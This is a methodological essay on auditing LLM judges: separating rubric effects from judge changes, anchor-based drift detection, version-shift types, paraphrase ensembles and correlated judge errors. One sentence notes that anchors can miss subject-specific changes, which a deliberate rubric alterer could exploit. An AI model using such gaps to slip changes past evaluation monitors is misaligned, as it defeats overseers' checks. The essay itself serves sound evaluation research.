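Developers often change the rubric and the judge at about the same time. After a new judge takes over, developers cannot tell from the scores alone why they changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this one half of the problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". To resolve the problem, developers can run both rubrics under both judges on the same items. The approval rates below are invented for illustration.

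| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old rubric | 60% | 63% |
| New rubric | 66% | 70% |

The effect of the rubric is the difference between the rows, taken separately for each judge:

- rubric effect under the old judge = 66 − 60 = 6 points
- rubric effect under the new judge = 70 − 63 = 7 points
- interaction = 7 − 6 = 1 point

The interaction is the amount by which the rubric's effect depends on the judge. The 10-point rise consists of 6 points from the rubric, 3 from the judge and 1 from the interaction. A developer who compared only the old rubric and judge with the new rubric and judge might attribute the whole rise to the rubric.

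Approval rates show only the net shift, so the auditor should also keep the individual verdicts and record which replies were unreadable. In an experiment with debating judges, Yang and colleagues' program counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A and kept no record of them. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points after debate, but the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

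One cell may be impossible to fill. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score student essays and lost access to one, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through. A developer in that position cannot run the new rubric under the old judge, but may still have the old judge's verdicts under the old rubric. In the example, the remaining cells are 60%, 63% and 70%. Changing the judge under the old rubric accounts for 3 points of the rise, and changing the rubric under the new judge accounts for 7. The interaction cannot be estimated, but 7 points is the more useful figure for a developer who will use the new judge anyway.

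How large interactions are in practice varies a great deal. Asgari and colleagues graded the original hand-written list and its fourth revision with three Claude judges. The pass rate for correct reports fell from 100% to 6% under Haiku and from 97% to 6% under both Sonnet and Opus, so there was almost no interaction. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a large one when they replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2. They measured how widely each judge's scores for 48 research proposals were spread, as a standard deviation:

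| | Original rubric | Paraphrased rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 3.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

The paraphrase narrowed the spread by 0.07 under the old version and widened it by 0.22 under the new one. An auditor who tested the paraphrase only on the old version would have concluded that it had little effect.

Other studies suggest that a rubric's effect under one judge is a poor guide to its effect under another. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), prompt style alone explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while the combination of prompt and judge explained 5.6%. Sunkavalli paraphrased the essay rubrics and ranked the judges from harshest to most lenient under each wording. The two rankings were very similar for Portuguese essays (rank correlation 0.89) but much less so for English ones (0.56).

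Researchers disagree about whether the rubric or the judge has more effect on how strict the grading is. Asgari and colleagues conclude that the rubric's content sets the strictness and that the choice of judge adds only a few points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found the reverse. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but switching models changed it by up to 56.1. The findings probably differ because the rubrics left different amounts to the judge. Asgari and colleagues' three judges came from one family and mostly answered narrow factual questions. When the judges used a general 1-to-5 scale instead, and only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. A vague rubric therefore needs the full two-by-two design more than a precise one does.

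### Detecting a changed judge with anchors

The two-by-two design suits a planned change. But a provider may also update a model without telling anyone, and then the developer doesn't know when to run the comparison. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a method for this case. If a judge continuously scores a live product and the scores start to fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. To tell which, Li adds an anchor set, a fixed set of items with fixed human labels that the current judge keeps re-scoring. Changes to the product cannot affect the anchors, so if their scores move, the scoring has changed.

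In Li's main set-up, the judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor for every five live items. The judge's score y and the human label h both run from 0 to 1, and the gap between them is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and human agree, and a lower value means the judge is harsher. Before monitoring begins, Li calculates the average gap, q, over the whole anchor set. A judge that was always somewhat harsh will not set off an alarm, because the test checks only for changes from q.

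The test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a stake of 1, and each re-scored anchor multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the new score arrives. If the judge has not changed, g equals q on average, so the average multiplier is 1 and the stake has no tendency to grow. If the judge has become harsher, g tends to fall below q and the winnings compound. A separate bet uses g − q to detect a more lenient judge.

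The alarm threshold comes from a result known as Ville's inequality. In a fair game that starts with a stake of 1, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. Because this covers the whole game, the auditor can look after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm. With R criteria and two directions there are 2R bets, so Li raises the alarm when any stake reaches

2R / α

where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole period. With five criteria and α = 10%, the threshold is 100. Suppose that q is 0.5, λ stays at 1 and every anchor has a gap of 0.4, meaning that the judge now scores 0.2 lower relative to the human label. The stake grows by 10% each time and passes 100 at the 49th anchor, after 245 live items. Real scores vary more, so detection usually takes longer.

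An ordinary significance test does not allow this kind of checking because its 5% error rate holds for only one look at the data. A developer who looks after every score gets many chances of a false alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that p-values lose their guarantee when the data determine when to stop, but the products of such bets do not. Li repeated a standard z-test after every anchor and got false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. A classical change detector that Li calibrated beforehand kept false alarms to 8% but caught a real version change in only 8% of runs.

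The last component attributes an alarm to either the judge or the product. A second betting process monitors the live scores for a decline. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the live alarm (the guard window), the verdict is "judge". Otherwise, a live alarm leads to the verdict "system", Li's word for the product. The guard window is needed because a harsher judge also lowers the live scores and may trigger the live alarm first. Widening the window delays any verdict against the product but does not raise the probability of a false verdict against the judge above α.

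### What the anchors caught

Li tested the method in simulation on human-rated answers from an AI assistant, using streams of 1,200 items with a change after the 300th. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. Li reports a rate of 97% in a comparison with other detectors, probably because that comparison leaves out alarms that came before the change. The new judge was slightly more lenient, so it could not have triggered an alarm about falling live scores. The result therefore shows that the anchors are sensitive, but it is little evidence that the method identifies the right cause.

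The harder test kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt, which reserved the top score for flawless work and required the lower score in cases of doubt. This also lowered the live scores. With a guard window of 300 items, the method attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, up from 91 with a window of 50. On a second dataset, of summaries, it did so in every run with the 300-item window. But in half of these runs the product had also got worse, and the method is designed to report "judge" in that situation, so a developer who took the verdict to mean that the product was fine would miss a real decline.

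The strict-prompt test also shows that "judge" in Li's method means the model and its instructions together, so either an edited rubric or an updated model can trigger an alarm. An auditor can tell which one changed by re-scoring the anchors under both the frozen rubric and the current one. If the scores under the frozen rubric have moved, the model has changed, but if only the scores under the current rubric have moved, the edit caused the shift.

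Detection depended heavily on how much re-scoring the developer paid for:

| Anchors | Re-scoring | Version change caught, assistant answers | Version change caught, summaries | Median delay in live items (answers, summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 per 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 660, 810 |
| 150 | 1 per 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 652, 516 |
| 200 | 1 per 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 498, 555 |

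The number of anchors and the rate of re-scoring rise together, so the table doesn't show which matters more. The rate is the more likely explanation, since one anchor per 20 items gives only 45 re-scorings in the 900 items after the change, while one per 5 gives 180. Too few re-scorings can also lead to the wrong conclusion. When Li simulated a much harsher judge with the smallest set-up, the method attributed the change to the product rather than the judge in 48 of 60 runs.

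Sunkavalli needed far fewer anchors. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of a judge was enough to detect four of five version changes with at least 86% probability. Those four changes moved the average score by 45 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, while the fifth moved it by only 19 points and needed about 100 essays. Sunkavalli's method is a single planned comparison of each essay's two scores, so differences in essay quality cancel. Li's method has to detect a change at an unknown time while drawing anchors one by one. A developer who knows when a judge was updated can therefore use Sunkavalli's smaller check, and the later discussion of sample sizes gives formulas for it.

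The mix of correct and flawed items matters as well as their number. Asgari and colleagues calculated that a rubric passing only 6% of correct reports would still be 89% accurate on a set in which nine reports in ten were flawed. They recommend giving both the share of correct items passed and the share of flawed items caught.

### What kind of change it is

Knowing that a judge has changed does not tell a developer what to do about it. Zhang and Yang separate three kinds of change, using a simple model of how a judge produces a score:

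s = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of an item on several criteria, w is the weight it gives to each, b is its general leniency, and g converts the result into a score. (This g is unrelated to Li's gap.) They tested upgrades of three open-weight judges, whose parameters they could freeze, on 348 proposals for machine-learning research.

| Kind of change | What moves | Example | Remedy |
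|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | b, so all scores rise or fall together | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations | Recalibrate the scores |
| Order | w, so some items change places | Gemma 3 to 4 became stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | g flattens, so most items get the same score | Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals one score | Do not use the new judge |

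Recalibration can't correct a change in how the judge ranks proposals. If two proposals both scored 6 under the old judge and now score 5 and 8, no formula can convert 6 into both new scores. The Mistral case is also easy to miss, because the new version still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and only its scores no longer distinguished between them.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the judges, using 48 anchors: 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The auditor first checks for lost resolution, where more than half of the scores are identical or the scores of sound and flawed proposals barely differ. The auditor then checks for a problem with order, where the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a rerun. If neither problem appears but more than 10% of the anchors cross the threshold for acceptance, the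 auditor recalibrates.

The categories overlap more in practice than in the model. On all three upgrades, the old and new versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself. Zhang and Yang class the Qwen upgrade as mainly a change of origin, but by the audit's test even that upgrade would need complete re-scoring. They settled the thresholds after seeing much of the data, then applied them unchanged to two later upgrades, one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek. Both times, the audit indicated that recalibration was needed.

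About 24 anchors were enough if they included both sound and flawed proposals and the new judge still worked properly. But anchors are better for detecting a change than for measuring its size. The new Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on a wider pool of 220 proposals, where the confidence interval included zero. For the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchors understated the shift, which was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool.

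One possible reason is that the average shift depends on the mix of weak and strong proposals. On the pool, Gemma was stricter under the new version by 0.80 standard deviations on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on those they had rated highest. An auditor who wants to know how far live verdicts have moved should therefore also compare the two versions on a sample of live material, even if it has no labels. Anchors can also miss a change that affects only one subject, which someone altering a rubric on purpose could exploit.

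### Placebo edits

A new rule usually makes a rubric longer, and the extra text may affect the judge regardless of its content. Zhang and Yang controlled for a similar effect with a placebo. To test whether two versions of a judge disagreed because one had more information about a proposal, they gave both versions the same short list of facts about it. The placebo was a list of similar length and form that contained only general statements about the field.

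The real facts reduced the disagreement between versions by 0.06 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero. The placebo reduced it by 0.17 for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma, though only Qwen's result was statistically clear. So the irrelevant list had at least as much effect as the relevant one, and any benefit probably came from the format. Without the placebo, a somewhat larger effect of the facts could easily have been mistaken for an effect of knowledge.

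The same control would work for a rubric. Suppose that a new rule of 30 words raises the approval rate from 60% to 66%. The auditor replaces it with 30 words in the same position and tone that should not affect any verdict, such as a statement that responses may use metric or US units. If approval rises to 64% with the placebo, only 2 of the 6 points come from what the rule says. (These figures are invented too.)

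Text that has no effect on a judge is hard to find. Even the version numbers and review notes in Weng and colleagues' test made judges slightly stricter. Judges also differ in how they respond to irrelevant text. When Zhang and Yang attached one proposal's list of defects to a different, sound proposal, the old Qwen lowered its score by 0.95 points on average and the new Qwen by 0.30. An auditor who changes both the rubric and the judge should therefore run the placebo under each judge.

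### Objections to a fixed reference

Freezing a rubric preserves its faults. If a developer had frozen the strict list that Opus wrote from scratch, the label-based revision that repaired it would have looked like a very large departure from the reference. Comparison with a frozen rubric shows the direction and size of a change, but an auditor needs human labels to tell whether the change was an improvement. Agreement among judges can't replace those labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using labels made judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

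Human labels can also be biased or out of date. Sunkavalli uses the human essay scores to fix the zero point of the scale and does not treat them as the truth. Li warns that if people's standards change, a disagreement between the judge and the anchors may not be the judge's error. In Asgari and colleagues' work on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, human annotators had accepted answers with small errors in minor details, and so did a rubric revised to match their labels. Opus then removed this exemption from the rubric, on the grounds that a misquoted number is unfaithful to the source however minor the detail. The share of human-approved answers that passed fell from 71% to 46%. Some developers would prefer the stricter rubric. Comparing a rubric with the labels measures its distance from the annotators' standard, so a developer has to decide whether to enforce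 that standard.

Another objection is that a developer who rents a judge through an online service can't freeze it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) identified 37 suspected changes among models at seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, two providers declined to give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect such changes with few tokens, by repeatedly sending prompts on which even a tiny change to the model noticeably alters the output. The method can show that a model has changed, but not whether its verdicts have, so it works best as a signal to re-score the anchors. A developer can avoid the problem by running an open-weight judge on their own computers, if one is good enough.

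The most difficult objection is that good revisions also change verdicts, so a developer who treats every departure from the reference as a fault can never improve the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026), a system for generating rubrics, has a reviewing model compare the grades an answer received under the old and new criteria. Under its instructions, a changed verdict does not by itself justify a revision. The model has to find a criterion that now catches a confirmed fault, check that the task supports that criterion, and reject changes that would exclude valid answers.

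Asgari and colleagues tested ways of automating this decision. The simplest method accepts a revision only if it does little or no damage on a set of labelled reports. In nine of ten series, it rejected both proposed revisions, which protected the rubric but would also have kept a bad one in place. In the tenth, it accepted a revision that changed no verdict on the four labelled systems. On eight other systems, the revised rubric passed 71% of correct reports, compared with 96% for the original.

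A finer method judges each check separately. It keeps any check that was the only one to catch some flawed report, and it doesn't add a check that fails a correct report. Asgari and colleagues' most reliable method used these rules and also froze every check that came from a person or from labelled examples. On the security reports, it kept nine of ten series within 5 points of their starting quality.

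In one series of revisions on RAGTruth, the rules for individual checks allowed changes that raised the share of faithful answers passed from 71% to 86% and the share of unfaithful answers caught from 89% to 93%. Adding the freeze blocked both gains entirely. In another series, the share of faithful answers passed fell to 59% under the same rules alone, and adding the freeze prevented this drop.

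## The view that agreement across prompts and judges reveals biased wording

A developer who writes a rubric for a new task may have no earlier version to freeze and no human labels to check it against. An auditor can then only compare verdicts with one another. The auditor words the same criteria in several ways, gives each version to several judges, and trusts a verdict more if it stays the same across wordings and judges. If one wording keeps producing verdicts that the others don't, the auditor suspects that wording.

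A bias caused by a particular phrase should affect only the prompts that contain it, and a bias specific to one model should affect only that model's verdicts. If the verdict stays the same when both the wording and the judge change, it is therefore more likely to depend on the answer under evaluation. This argument fails if all the wordings or all the judges share a bias.

### What to vary

| Design | What it can reveal | What it misses |
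|---|---|---|
| One judge, many wordings | A wording whose verdicts differ from the rest | Habits that the judge has under every wording |
| Many judges, one rubric | A judge whose verdicts differ from the rest | Any effect of the wording |
| Many judges, each with every wording | Whether a wording moves all the judges or only some | Errors common to every judge and wording |

No number of judges reading the same rubric can reveal an effect of its wording, because the wording never changes. The same is true of statistics from a single run of one judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten criteria each, then calculated how consistently the criteria ranked the answers. This reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts, about 5% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for verdicts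 known to be correct, so it mostly described the set of answers. Zhu concludes that any claim about a judge's response to wording requires varied phrasings, and that other claims about the judge require either varied phrasings or correct labels.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that if a judge tends to favour one system's answers, adding more judges reduces that error but adding more items does not. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that groups of two judges reduced bias and that groups of more than three brought little further benefit.

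### Voting and averaging over paraphrases

A paraphrase ensemble is a set of differently worded prompts that ask one judge for the same verdict. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five judge models on 12 datasets, using ensembles of an original prompt and four paraphrases. A model wrote the paraphrases, and people reviewed them. One paraphrase changed "Is the response understandable?" to a question about whether the response was clear and easy to comprehend.

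There are several ways to combine the five scores. For two invented items, three of the rules give these results:

| Scores under five wordings | Average | Most common score | Score given by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 2, 5 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 2, 3, 5 | 3.6 | 4 | None |

When no score has more than half of the votes, the auditor can discard the item or fall back on the average. Subasic and colleagues compared the rules on three datasets with human scores, measuring how closely the combined scores correlated with the human ones:

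| Dataset | Original prompt alone | Most common score | Average | More than half, other items discarded | More than half, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Requiring more than half of the votes gives the highest correlations, probably in part because it leaves out the difficult items. When those items get their average score instead, the correlation falls on all three datasets, and on two of them it is lower than with plain averaging. Averaging is the more convincing improvement because it beats the original prompt everywhere without discarding any items. But Subasic and colleagues did not compare it with running the original prompt five times, so some of the gain may come from repetition rather than varied wording.

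On tasks with a rating scale, most wordings gave the same score on only 59% of items. The original prompt gave this consensus score on 44% of items. Subasic and colleagues take this to mean that most single-prompt verdicts disagree with the consensus, but 41% of items had no consensus. If the 44% is a share of all items, the original prompt matched the consensus on about three-quarters of the items that had one. On yes-or-no tasks, it matched the consensus 95% of the time.

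If a judge's verdict on one item changes with the rubric's wording, the item may be borderline or the rubric unclear about it, and a person should look at it. If one wording shifts verdicts in the same direction on many items, compared with the other wordings, that wording is suspect.

Disagreement among judges can also help locate unclear clauses. *Agreement Without Alignment* rewrote the clauses on which five judges disagreed most, which made the judges agree more with one another but not with people. On a set of news summaries, their agreement rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the same number of other clauses, chosen at random, had almost no effect, so disagreement did identify the clauses that mattered on that dataset, but there was no clear gain on two others. A clause that makes judges disagree may also be unclear without favouring either answer.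 Looking for disagreement can therefore flag clauses that aren't biased, and it can miss biased clauses that are clear.

Subasic and colleagues found that combining verdicts from different wordings gave more reliable results than combining verdicts from different models, or varying both. They suggest that varying the prompts may matter more than varying the models. But they also found that the choice of model was the largest source of disagreement. Five wordings given to one judge may agree more because the same tendencies affect all five verdicts. If so, the higher reliability doesn't mean that the verdicts are more often right.

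### Detecting a wording effect or diluting it

Averaging verdicts over an ensemble of wordings dilutes the effect of a biased wording, while comparing verdicts between wordings can detect it. Suppose that one of five wordings raises the share of verdicts for the more cautious response by 10 percentage points, and the other four are neutral. Averaging over all five reduces the bias to 2 points. This may be good enough for training labels, but the average does not show where the remaining bias came from. An auditor who compares the biased wording's verdicts with those of the other four on the same items finds the full 10-point difference.

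If four of the five wordings have the slant, averaging leaves 8 of the 10 points. The comparison then wrongly identifies the one neutral wording as the exception.

Averages also cope badly with distorted judges. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* simulated judges that had become too harsh, too generous or reluctant to use extreme scores. These distortions reduced the fit between a plain average of ten judges and the target scores by up to 40%. Models trained to combine the judges' scores were much more stable, but they had learned from the target scores, which an auditor without labels doesn't have. (Whether voting protects against a rubric that someone has altered on purpose is a question for a later section.)

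Running every wording on every item takes many model calls, so Subasic and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the consensus, and ran the other wordings only when it predicted a mismatch. They estimate that this cuts the calls per item from five to about two, but their calculation assumes that every item is stable. If only 44% are, as on the rating scales, the same figures give about three calls. The shortcut also suits dilution better than detection, because the classifier missed about 15% of the unstable items, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find.

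### Separating shared from judge-specific effects

With several judges and several wordings, an auditor can ask whether a change of rubric moves the whole panel or only one model. Ba and colleagues do this with a statistical model of how confident each judge is that answer A is better than answer B. For item i, judge j and condition c (a particular rubric and answer order), let p be the judge's probability for A. Then

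log(p / (1 − p)) = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + ε

The left side is the log-odds of A. It is zero when the judge assigns A and B equal probabilities of winning, positive when the judge favours A and negative when it favours B. On this scale, the effects of the item, the judge and the rubric can be added.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| qᵢ | The panel's overall preference for A on this item |
| aⱼ | How strongly the judge follows that preference |
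| bⱼ | The judge's general tendency to choose A |
| δ_c | The shift that the condition causes across the panel |
| κⱼ_c | How far this judge's shift differs from the panel's |
| ε | Whatever the other terms leave unexplained |

The original rubric and answer order serve as the baseline, so δ and κ are zero there. Suppose that a judge has a = 1 and b = 0.2, and that q = 0.8. Its log-odds are 1.0, which is a probability of 73% for A. A new rubric with δ = −0.5 lowers the log-odds to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. If this judge also has κ = −0.3, the log-odds fall to 0.2 and the probability to 55%. The rubric has cost A 18 points with this judge, 11 of them from the shared effect and 7 from the judge's own reaction. (These values are invented.)

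A large shared effect suggests that replacing the judge won't solve the problem, because the new wording pushes the whole panel towards one answer. But like the net shift, the shared effect is meaningful only if A always stands for the same kind of response.

The fitting procedure also defines the shared effect as the average over judges. If we ignore some statistical smoothing, δ = −0.5 could mean that all five judges moved by −0.5, or that one moved by −2.5 and the other four didn't move. An auditor has to check the judge-specific effects before calling a shift shared.

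Finally, a change in a rubric's meaning can produce a shared effect, just as a bias can. Under Ba and colleagues' strict rubric, any material error should make a response lose, while under their standard rubric the judge should choose the better or correct option. The two rubrics differ in meaning, so some verdicts should change.

The effect of a prompt change can differ greatly between judges. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave six judges a stricter prompt for checking the work of coding agents. Accuracy rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and fell by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. The average change over the six judges was only 1.4 points, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed these large changes.

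### From the model to a risk score

Ba and colleagues use the fitted model to estimate which of a panel's majority verdicts are likely to be wrong. For each judge, they predict the probability of A from the other judges' responses to the item. They then calculate three warning signs:

- uncertainty, which is highest when the average prediction is near 50%
- mismatch, which rises when a judge's own probability differs from the prediction or is itself close to 50%
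- sensitivity, which is the size of the shifts that δ and κ produce on this item

Each becomes a percentile, relative to a separate set of unlabelled items. For sensitivity, Ba and colleagues calculate one percentile for the shared shifts and another for the judge-specific ones, and keep the higher. With the three percentiles written as U, C and S, the risk score is

risk = 1 − [(1 − U)(1 − C)(1 − S)]^(1/3)

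On one item, three of five judges chose B although A was correct. The percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk of 0.794. Because the formula multiplies the complements of the percentiles, one extreme percentile is enough to produce a high risk. In another case, every judge chose the wrong answer. A vote count would have made that verdict look completely safe, but swapping the order of the answers produced unusually large shifts, and the risk was 0.967.

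The best test of the method on rubric wording uses LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers to instructions. Ba and colleagues ran five open-weight judges under three rubrics (standard, strict and evidence-first) and two answer orders, which gave six conditions and 30 judgements per item. The majority verdict under the original condition was wrong 37% of the time.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The risk score reached 0.654 and the best baseline 0.640. This gain of 0.014 is smaller than the variation between the five random splits of the data, each of which had only 83 test items. The risk score also used six times as many judgements as the baselines, which used only the five from the original condition.

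The results don't show how much the rubric changes contributed, because the sensitivity measure pools them with the order swaps. The method also performed poorly where it is most needed, on items where the panel strongly favoured one answer. Among those items in LLMBar, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance. The method did better on some larger benchmarks, but those had no rubric changes.

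### How many judges a panel is worth

The strongest objection to this view is that judges make the same mistakes. If they do, several matching verdicts may provide little more evidence than one.

The effective number of judges puts a figure on this. Suppose that k judges have equally variable errors, each with variance v, and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of their average error contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to rv:

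variance of the average = [kv + k(k − 1)rv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

For n independent judges, the variance would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The panel is equivalent to k independent judges when r is 0 and to one judge when r is 1. When r is above 0, n approaches 1/r as k grows, so adding judges can never raise n above 1/r.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The average correlation between errors was 0.391:

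n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

The ceiling is 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time. Kohli estimates that differences in item difficulty, which can lead judges to make the same errors, explain only 7% to 14% of the gap. Some of the correlation may come from ambiguous items, since ten human labels were worth only 5.8 independent ones by the same measure.

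Rewording the prompt left the effective number of independent judges at 2.17, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Kohli changed the prompt for all nine judges together, so this doesn't test a panel that mixes wordings. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, come closer by running five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt. The resulting ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Errors were no more correlated between judges with the same prompt style than between judges with different styles, so varying the style did not make the judges more independent.

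More capable judges did not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses, counting ties as wrong:

| Panel | Effective judges | Majority verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ten small judges | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small judges | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges make few errors, though they share most of them, so their panel is the most accurate. The effective number measures how much the judges add to one another, so it is a poor guide to which panel to use.

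The implied number of effective judges can rise while a panel's verdicts get worse. In a simulation, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels of items on which judges with a strong position bias had supported the wrong answer. As the share of reversed items rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied number of effective judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the accuracy of the verdicts with the strongest agreement fell to 79%.

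Repeated votes from one model add even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes from a Qwen3 judge, so any number of its votes is worth less than 1.1 independent votes. Peng and colleagues tested majority voting on part of RuVerBench, their benchmark of 2,458 human-labelled checks on research reports and coding agents' work. Most of the gain came within the first three to five votes. Voting can average out random variation but can't correct an error the judge makes every time.

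RuVerBench also provides some evidence against the most pessimistic reading. The errors of its three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. If each judge is wrong about 8% of the time, independent judges would share about 4% of their combined errors, so an overlap of 16% implies a correlation of roughly 0.2. That is well below the 0.56 among Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges. One possible reason is that RuVerBench uses narrow, checkable criteria. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other on task quality, but only 58% and 66% as much on two subjective rubrics.

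Correlated errors are less of a problem for comparing wordings than for trusting a verdict. If nine judges make the same mistake under both wordings, the mistake cancels out in the comparison. But the auditor still can't count each judge as a separate confirmation. When Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses on samples of 100 items, treating every vote as independent produced a significant difference in up to 28% of samples where a test based on items found none. A shift that appears in every judge may also reflect a habit common to language models, so people might see no difference between the two wordings.

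### When the rubric itself causes the agreement

Suppose a rubric for questions about medicines says, "Treat any mention of a dose as a safety risk." Every judge that follows this instruction will prefer the response without a dose, even if the user's doctor prescribed the drug and the user only wants to know what the label says. Judges that share no errors under a fair rubric might still agree on the wrong answer here. Their agreement shows that the instruction is clear and that they followed it. Better judges may agree on the wrong answer more often, since they follow instructions more reliably.

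In Ba and colleagues' model, the slanted rubric would be the baseline, so the slant would become part of q, the panel's preference on each item. An equivalent rewrite would have a δ near zero, so the audit would not detect the slant.

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, show how much agreement can depend on a shared rubric. They asked three frontier models to score writing. When each model wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was only about 0.24. When the models used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but wrote their own criteria, they recovered 62% of the total agreement. They conclude that much of the apparent reliability of judges may come from the shared rubric. A milder explanation is that judges with different rubrics measure different things, so their scores should differ even if each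 judge is reliable.

In one of their cases, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a pitch for a private tutoring company in China 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10, praising its presentation and growth figures, although China had banned such businesses in 2021. When the judges had to recall relevant facts and write their own rubric before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9. This case is harder to explain away because the earlier agreement had hidden a fault that two of the judges could recognize.

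To expose a slant that all the rewrites share, an auditor could have several people write rubrics from the developer's stated aim, without seeing the existing text. But these rubrics may differ for good reasons, and agreement alone can't separate those from bias. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 16 votes on the results of A/B tests were worth only about two independent ones. The paper recommends comparing how well judges agree with one another and how well they agree with known outcomes. Hossain and colleagues' methods, which account for shared errors, need about 100 trusted labels, far fewer than a full human evaluation would.

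## How much of the movement is wording and how much is noise

Some researchers think that reports of language models reacting strongly to wording mostly reflect poor measurement. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, wording each request in 12 ways. On multiple-choice questions, the usual scoring program compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options. Scored this way, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. When a language-model judge instead compared the model's written reply with the correct answer, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The ranking of four open-weight models also became more consistent across wordings, with the rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Hua and colleagues conclude that rigid scoring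 had often missed correct answers that came in an unexpected form.

Vague prompts are another possible cause. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, point out that many studies use prompts that state neither the task nor the permitted answers. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a general-knowledge test had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across ten such prompts, compared with 0.6 points across ten prompts that stated both. However, the fuller prompts lowered accuracy on a set of news articles.

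A judge's verdict could also change because its output is partly random, the item is a near tie, or the new wording changes the rubric's meaning.

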